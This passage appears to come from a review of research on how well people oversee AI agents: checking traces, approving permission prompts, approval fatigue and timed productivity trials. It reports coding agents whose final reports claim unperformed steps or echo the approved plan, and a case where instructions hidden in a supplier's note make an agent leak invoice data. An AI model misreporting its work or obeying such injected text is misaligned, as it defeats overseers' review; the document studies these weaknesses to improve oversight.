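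In October 2026, the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, and checked small samples by hand. The results from the 420 included papers were similar, with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53 but falling short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

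That last finding is exploratory, and it doesn't show that explanations improved checking. If an AI is better than the person at the task, an explanation that makes the person agree more often will raise their score even if they verify nothing. The pooled measure also combines outcomes such as speed and accuracy, so a gain could mean people finished faster, made fewer errors, or both.

### Fact-checking with newer assistants

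In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared ten kinds of help for people checking AI-written sentences. Some raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, while others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Verdicts and confidence scores led raters to over-rely on the AI. Evidence alone helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong, which fits the verifiability argument and the earlier results with Wikipedia passages.

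As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. Most experiments last a single session, too short to show such a change.

Unaided raters rated about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Jain and colleagues then sent people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI was least confident, and took a majority vote among several raters. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also had the evidence.

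Rating only the 280 uncertain sentences would take people about 60 hours, compared with about 420 for the whole set. These estimates assume about 5.5 ratings per sentence, as in the unaided experiment, and that the uncertain sentences are no slower to check. Almost all of the reduction comes from choosing which sentences people check. This selection also leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked, so it works only as well as the confidence scores do.

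*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in another fact-checking experiment. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was confident, they put in less effort, yet they still gave too much weight to their own judgment and were less accurate than the AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Also showing those people the AI's estimate added almost no benefit.

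Two experiments from 2026 test how well people catch the errors of more recent assistants. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) focused on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, up from 28.4% unaided. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, the latter too small a rise to distinguish from chance.

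Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts and asking people only about the parts where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 on a task that required searching for facts, but did not improve on detecting deception. The researchers suspect that splitting the questions directed attention to what a conversation was about rather than to whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

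*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked cases against a series of requirements with the help of an AI's recommendations. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements, whereas unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement. Reviewers with AI help still relied on it too much at times, but they gained more from accepting its correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance.

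AI critiques, which point out possible flaws in an output, are another form of help. Jain and colleagues describe earlier results with CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for critiquing code, as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### Faster checking or less checking

An explanation saves time without reducing accuracy when it points people to something they can check, checking it takes less time than redoing the work, and they catch as many of the AI's errors as they would without the explanation. The highlighted maze routes probably meet these conditions, but no one published how much time they saved. Reading ChatGPT's explanations instead of passages saved people a minute and a half per claim. Average accuracy was the same, but people were worse at judging the claims ChatGPT got wrong, so much of the time saved came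 from reduced scrutiny.

The difference would matter to the analyst in Lijo's thought experiment, who has to check a one-page brief against three companies' filings. With a page reference beside each figure, the analyst could compare it with the original in seconds. A paragraph on why the figures seem reasonable would take time to read, and the analyst would still have to make the comparison. But page references can't reveal an important figure that the draft left out. An analyst who looked up only the cited numbers would finish sooner partly because they didn't look for omissions.

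## Experiments on reviewing what an agent did

Unlike a one-page brief, which shows most of what a reader has to check, an agent's answer comes at the end of a long series of steps. A mistake in any step can make the answer wrong, and the overseer may have been doing something else while the agent worked. Experiments on how well people review this kind of work are recent and small, with between 12 and 48 participants each. In the only experiment that timed reviews of both a redesigned trace and an ordinary one, people using the redesigned trace finished slightly sooner and felt more confident, but they caught no more errors.

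### Returning to a web agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent operates a web browser, runs code, and handles files. The overseer can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that can't be undone. Afterwards, they can read a trace of the agent's steps, with links to screenshots.

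In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent was slow, and most participants said they would want to leave it running and come back later. But they found the trace wordy and repetitive when they returned to it, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

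The pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The cart held only two of the three items, but the log listed all three as added, and the participant believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

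Some participants had doubts but didn't check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A better display would not have helped this person, who had already seen the warning sign.

It was also hard to say what counted as an error, and outside a laboratory two careful overseers can disagree about whether an agent made one. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but thought five was good enough. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for instance by using the average price or only the weekend price.

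### Three summaries of a finished task

In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, looked at tasks the agent had finished and judged whether its answers were correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave them three kinds of summary, made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was also always on the screen.

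| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 4.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The times include thinking aloud and typing reasons. Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it, partly because it showed little about the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

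This is weak evidence for ranking the designs. Each design had its own three tasks, so the specification's errors may have been easier to detect. The gap between the best and worst detection rates is also only six judgments out of 23.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can give this impression by showing a sensible order of steps without showing that the agent did one of them badly. Others were reassured by seeing evidence on the screen, although some of them hadn't opened all of it. Several participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed actions leaves out.

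### A faster interface with the same detection rate

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the specification. Twelve new participants, all from a large technology company, each judged eight finished answers, four with each. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

The new interface listed requirements and assumptions beside the trace. Clicking one scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants could use the web freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they could continue. Timing stopped when they submitted a verdict, so it excluded the time they then spent rating their confidence from 1 to 7 and explaining their decision.

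| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, all answers | 232.9 seconds | 221.3 seconds |
| Average time when participants found an error | 270.8 seconds | 229.6 seconds |
| Average time when they missed an error | 251.9 seconds | 234.5 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

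Based on counts derived from the published averages, participants caught 54% of the wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because participants rejected no correct answers, whereas they had rejected two with the ordinary trace.

Participants found errors 41 seconds (15%) faster with the new interface, but the true saving could be zero. The saving was 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 1.54 to a loss of 0.12. Across all answers, the saving was 0.29 standard deviations, with an interval from a saving of 1.95 to a loss of 1.26. The 41-second comparison also includes only the errors that people found, and those errors, or the people who found them, may have differed between the two interfaces.

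The rise in confidence after a missed error was larger, at 0.85 standard deviations, but its interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The estimate is based on only 22 errors, missed by at most 12 people. The calculation also treats the two sets of ratings as independent, which probably makes the interval too narrow.

The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a green tick, which made the mistake look more official. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as a sum or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

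Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have narrowed the differences in the results. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. In ordinary use, people might well review faster than they did in this experiment and miss more mistakes.

### Why running tests did not expose the faults

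In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants reviewing code left 43 of 71 hidden faults in place, even though they could run the code and the instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. Dissanayake and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the fault.

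Judging by behaviour alone, the participants were diligent, since they did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 23 attempts the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. In another 40 they examined a specific risk in the requirements, though in five of these it was the wrong risk.

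A test exposes a fault only if its input triggers the fault. In the Billing task, where the code ignored refunds, a participant could test a cancelled charge, get the right total and move on. That test checks a real requirement, but its result doesn't depend on how the code handles refunds. On another task, a participant realised that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, so they tested this themselves and the code failed.

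Most failures therefore occurred before participants had produced any evidence of the fault, since those who did produce it usually recognised it. Rerunning tests that already pass adds to oversight time but barely raises the detection rate.

Participants were usually confident even when they had missed a fault, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the fault remained. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

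After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the fault. Because every participant received this feedback, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback rather than from practice. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

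Obvious failures also seemed to make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task on which the supplied checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds, reviewers will be least alert with a reliable agent, whose errors come after long runs of good work.

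More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners in Python, the language used in the study, fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Groups of programmers with different skill levels may therefore find very different shares of the faults in the same review time.

### Speed, confidence and detection together

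The evidence is strongest that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the programming study, confidence poorly predicted whether participants found errors. People who had missed an error were more confident when they used the new trace interface. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained more confidence than accuracy from a model's explanations. These studies used different tasks and displays, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a quirk of one design.

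The claim that a faster display leaves detection unchanged is much less certain. People caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, which is compatible with a true difference of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The faster display could make people better or worse at finding errors, and a study of this size would probably miss either effect. The time saving is also uncertain.

People sometimes caught more errors when they took longer. In the study of three summaries, they were slowest with the specification and caught the most errors with it. In the programming study, participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the fault as on those where they missed it. A display that leads people to slow down at the right place could be worth the extra time, but a researcher who measured only time would count it as a failure.

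### Preventing bad actions and correcting them

The studies above concern people reviewing finished work. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who could step in while an agent was running. The 48 participants oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person was involved.

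The choice of strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but participants' success at intervening once such an action was visible didn't improve to the same degree. Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and their ratings differed most clearly in how much they trusted the agent.

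Chen and colleagues suggest that people need to recognise when a moment calls for their judgment, as well as have the controls to intervene. In the aquarium task, for example, Magentic-UI let users take over the browser at any time, but that didn't help anyone who hadn't noticed that the agent was estimating a price.

If planning prevents errors that people would otherwise fail to correct, a study that times only the review will make planning look like a waste of time. A fair comparison would add planning time to review time and count the harmful actions the agent still took.

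### What an agent's own report leaves out

The participants in these review studies could look at the whole trace or all of the code, but people at work often read less. A coding agent usually ends with a message about what it did, and a developer may read little else. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Baumann and colleagues assembled. They analysed the text with software and didn't test human readers.

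The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. This figure is bound to be low, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few readers need to know about each file the agent opened. But in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions. A developer therefore can't treat a report that omits most actions as a sign of bad work.

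Some of the agents' claims had no evidence in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no such command. A reviewer can catch these mistakes quickly by checking the log, but they are very hard to notice from the agent's message alone.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the report (*R*), the plan (*P*) and the log (*L*) to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. *C*(*R*, *X*), where *X* is *P* or *L*, is the length of the longest series of steps that *R* and *X* both contain in the same order, divided by the length of *R*. They measured drift as *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*), which is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the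 log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file and edits it twice. If the report describes reading, editing and testing, it matches all three steps of the plan, for a score of 1, and two of the three steps in the log, for a score of 2/3. The drift is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

The median drift was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But drift increased the further an agent had departed from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from how drift is measured. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, so drift can't be positive. This limit doesn't apply to agents that abandoned much of their plan, and their reports did tend to resemble the plan more than the log, which would make them familiar and reassuring to an overseer who had approved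 the plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, check claims in these reports that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged that the log supported 66, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36. The two agreed so poorly that the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A developer who relied on a checker like this would save reading time but accept many unsupported claims.

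### Tools that point to the decisions worth checking

Longer traces don't solve the problem either. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found an agent's reasoning text useful only when they could keep up with it and understand it. Several research groups have therefore built tools that search the record and direct the overseer to a few important places.

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) describes a review method for systems that split a problem among several agents. A separate checker, trained on human judgments, estimates whether each agent has done its part correctly, and the overseer can start with the agents it flags. In one example, an agent that should subtract 3 eggs from 16 returns 5, and the agents that need its result also fail. An overseer who goes straight to the subtraction doesn't have to audit the rest. Sung and colleagues tried the method on mathematical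 reasoning problems and compared the checker's predictions with the known results.

An agent's choices can also matter without being plainly wrong. For example, an agent analysing data might drop incomplete records, which is often reasonable but changes which people the results describe. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) call such choices consequential decisions and introduce a test, AgentMonBench, to measure how well models find them in software projects.

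The test has three parts with 100 cases each. In the first, the researchers deleted some requirements from a project's documentation, and the model must find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't cover. In the second, they changed the code so that it no longer matches the documentation but still passes the existing tests, like the ignored refunds in the Billing task. The third uses real sessions in which a developer later objected to something the agent had done. The model gets only the part of the session before the objection and must identify the decision that needed checking.

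Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organises the record for the model. It groups related pieces of evidence, such as a request, the agent's action and its response, and links each piece to its source. On the real sessions, eight models working from the original record found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. With the tool, every model improved, and the range was 37% to 61%.

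Performance fell as the records got longer. For three of the models, the average success rate on the real sessions was 67% for the shortest third of records and 42% for the longest third. The tool raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 percentage points, but long records, which people most need help with, remained the hardest.

These scores are for models, not for people using the tool. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which the tool led a coding agent to disclose a problem it otherwise left unmentioned. In one, a model's test data had leaked into its training. The cases show that the tool can bring an important decision to a person's attention, but not how long the person takes to judge it or how often they judge it correctly.

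By a rough calculation, an overseer who looked only at what the best model flagged would see relevant evidence for about 61 of 100 decisions that needed checking. Participants in the programming study recognised the fault in 30 of the 35 attempts where they had revealing evidence. At that rate, the overseer would catch about 52 of the 100. Finding the others would still require reading the rest of the record, and any harmless decisions the model flagged would take extra time to check.

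## Experiments on approving actions one at a time

A permission prompt lets the overseer stop a harmful action that they might not be able to undo after a later review. But each prompt covers only one small step, and a developer may answer dozens or hundreds in a day. In short simulations published in 2026, people took about 8 to 40 seconds per prompt. In a much larger experiment, which did not report response times, people refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

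### What a prompt shows and how long people take

Most permission prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems. The command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The overseer would have to open the script to judge the command properly.

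Sometimes the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

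Hossain and colleagues tested whether more evidence helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 56.7% | 10.0% |
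| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 33.2 seconds | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Volunteers with the most detailed prompts took at least twice as long as those with the plainest, and caught many more of the unsafe actions. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per group the difference in unsafe approvals could be zero. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether or not the prompt stated the combined effect. At the median time per prompt, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the plainest version and 55 minutes with the version that stated the combined effect.

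People were faster in an experiment with more everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. In one group, 34 people each approved or denied all 18 actions, taking 142 seconds per person, or about 8 seconds per action. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of these.

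The share of errors that participants blocked depends on what counts as an error. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find harmless, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. If the phone call is not counted as an error, participants blocked about 68% of the errors.

No one appears to have published timings of developers answering prompts on their own projects. Developers' own accounts suggest that they only glance at many prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who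 carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% do this.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would start in auto mode by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment prepared for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous.

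The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Adding their review after the check would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether individuals got worse. Testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic didn't report how many testers were in the early and late groups.

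It also didn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test of the automated check. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as having the user's consent. It may be better at blocking clearly dangerous commands, like those in the August experiment.

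Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to favour the automated check. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found it plausible that the check does better than people answering constant prompts, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The chart Willison reproduced labels the participants "paid developers", while the main text calls them "paid professional testers", so it is unclear how much experience they had with such commands.

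Other features of the design could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The planted command may also have been easier to notice than a real danger, since the vendor changed only the prompt's text and the command didn't have to fit the agent's task.

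With 1,053 decisions, the average is precise to about two percentage points either way for similar testers and commands. But because each person made only one decision, the results can't show whether a few testers are reliably careful or all of them are careful now and then. A company choosing overseers could select reliably careful people, but if everyone's attention varied, it would have to change the working conditions instead.

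### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, 30 of which ask for something dangerous. If one refuses exactly those 30 and the other refuses 30 harmless prompts instead, both approve 97%, but their detection rates are 100% and zero.

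Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to push back. However, a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it just to ask for a change, whereas a command that runs some tests often has nothing to change. The gap between 3% and 39% could arise because users pay little attention to prompts, but it would also appear if they read prompts and plans carefully and more often found something they disliked in plans.

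Approval rates also leave out prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. This saves the overseer time, but nobody checks the actions before they run. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports studied, and 80 of those involved users who had approved everything in advance.

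Data on harm are more relevant than approval rates. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

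### Tiredness, habit and rarity

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" when people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Older research on human attention suggests three possible causes.

People get worse at noticing occasional signals when they watch for a long time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

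Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. A 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections. According to *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads* (Pan, 2026), half of those who clicked through did so in under two seconds. Factors other than repetition also matter, since Firefox users in the same study clicked through only about a third of the equivalent warnings, which had a different design. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of code reviewers, describes another influence, the "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to an alarm after it has repeatedly been wrong.

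Some evidence suggests that people habituate to agents' work over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose with experience, and their scrutiny declined. However, they reviewed finished code rather than answering approval prompts, and better code could explain some of the rise.

The remaining possible explanation is that dangerous permission prompts are rare, since most prompts are harmless. People miss more targets when there are few to find. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

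Anthropic's experiment can't separate these causes. The fall from 17% to 5% fits both declining vigilance and habituation, because testers who had answered more prompts had usually also worked for longer. To distinguish the two, researchers could give one group 50 prompts in an hour and another group the same 50 over an afternoon. The testers may also have reasonably concluded that the prompts in this environment were safe. The experiment can't measure how the rarity of dangerous commands affects testers, because no group saw such commands more often. Two rough data points are also too few to determine the shape of the fatigue curves that some researchers simulate.

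Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the decline over a session also explains only a small part of the problem. Mackworth's watchers and the people searching for tools caught most of their targets under the worst conditions, but they knew exactly what to look for, whereas nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew that judging the actions was their whole task, and half the actions were unsafe. They refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the plainest prompt. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap between their results to the instructions or to how rare the unsafe actions were.

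In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts, with a higher share of dangerous ones, did not block the dangerous ones more often. A model had already approved eight routine actions for a group of 44 people, who saw the remaining ten prompts. Seven of those went beyond the user's request, and the group blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% for the group that saw all 18 prompts. This suggests that repetition and rarity were not the main problems. The group with ten prompts spent 12 seconds on each instead of 8, so removing almost half the prompts cut the total time by only about 15%, to 120 seconds. The remaining prompts probably needed more thought.

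The task took minutes, which suggests that people make many of these errors before they have had time to get tired. A result from so short a task doesn't show whether people would benefit from fewer prompts over a working day.

### Requiring people to show that they understand

Another approach is to make approval harder with a comprehension gate, which blocks a risky action until the overseer has answered questions about what it will change and what could go wrong. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1* described a pilot study of such gates at the security conference DEF CON 34. In one version, the overseer types a prediction of the agent's next action before approving it, so each approval also tests how well the overseer can predict what the agent will do (simulatability).

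The pilot compared ordinary confirmation with these predictions and with questions written by the agent in high-school computer science classes. The planted faults included altered settings and side effects that the agent left out of its description. Sabri also aimed to test whether a compromised agent could use its questions to mislead the overseer. The design counts the faults students catch and the harmless requests they flag, which would give the false-alarm rate missing from Anthropic's experiment. But the published abstracts give no results or number of participants, so the pilot is not yet evidence that the gates work.

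Research on consent to privacy policies provides better evidence, though the task is quite different. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to read the policy of a children's learning app and answer six questions about it. Parents needed five correct answers to pass. In the versions where failing had no consequences, 97.3% of those who failed still gave consent. In the other versions, parents who failed had to review the material and retake the quiz before they could consent. Of those who retook it, 66.4% improved their scores, helped by knowing which questions they had got wrong.

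Slowing people down had less certain benefits. None of the redesigned policies clearly beat plain text on the first attempt at the quiz, when only 41.7% of parents passed even with the best redesign. Two versions split the policy into six pages and made parents spend at least five seconds on each, or 30 seconds in all. An extra 30 seconds on each of 100 permission prompts would take 50 minutes, before counting time spent on questions. That is hard to justify for routine commands, and Sabri proposes comprehension gates only for high-risk actions.

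## Timed trials of real work that include review

Experiments on single prompts or single reviews leave out much of what people do when they work with an agent, such as writing the request, waiting for the result, fixing mistakes, and sometimes starting over. A whole-task trial includes all of this by timing jobs from start to finish, some with AI and some without. But the total doesn't separate oversight from everything else, so researchers need a second source, such as screen recordings, to measure the time spent checking.

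### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

The best-known trial of this kind is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which used tools that are now several generations old. The researchers ran the trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

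Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, which included any changes they made after another developer reviewed the result, but not the reviewer's time.

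The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

To see where the time went, paid labellers watched 143 hours of screen recordings and marked what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The 27 labels included writing a prompt, waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up code the developer had accepted from it. Becker and colleagues discarded recordings that were broken, showed cheating or didn't match the reported times, which left 74. In the 44 of these where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

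The 9% probably understates oversight time, because it leaves out time developers spent testing the AI's code or thinking about whether it worked, which had separate labels. The labellers also started with the shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review.

Even so, the labelled review time can't explain the whole slowdown. A task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Without those 16 minutes, it would still take about 103. Some of the remaining time went on prompting and failed attempts. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI solution before deleting it and writing the code by hand.

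### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated the cut at 20%, which was off by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times they reported, close to the 25% based on video length.

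The developers misjudged the comparison between working with AI and working by hand. A developer who has just finished a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken by hand. The same problem affects anyone who says that an agent saves them time, even counting the time they spend checking its work.

### What the same data can and cannot show

METR published the data, and Lijo re-analysed them in October 2026. He reproduced the 19%, but showed that it is only one of two reasonable measures. The 19% is the change in time on a typical task, calculated by averaging ratios so that a halving and a doubling cancel out. A manager may care more about total hours, which rose by 24%. The two measures can differ whenever AI makes times more spread out. For example, if two tasks would each take 100 minutes by hand, but take 50 and 200 minutes with AI, the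 time on a typical task is unchanged by the first measure, but total time rises by a quarter.

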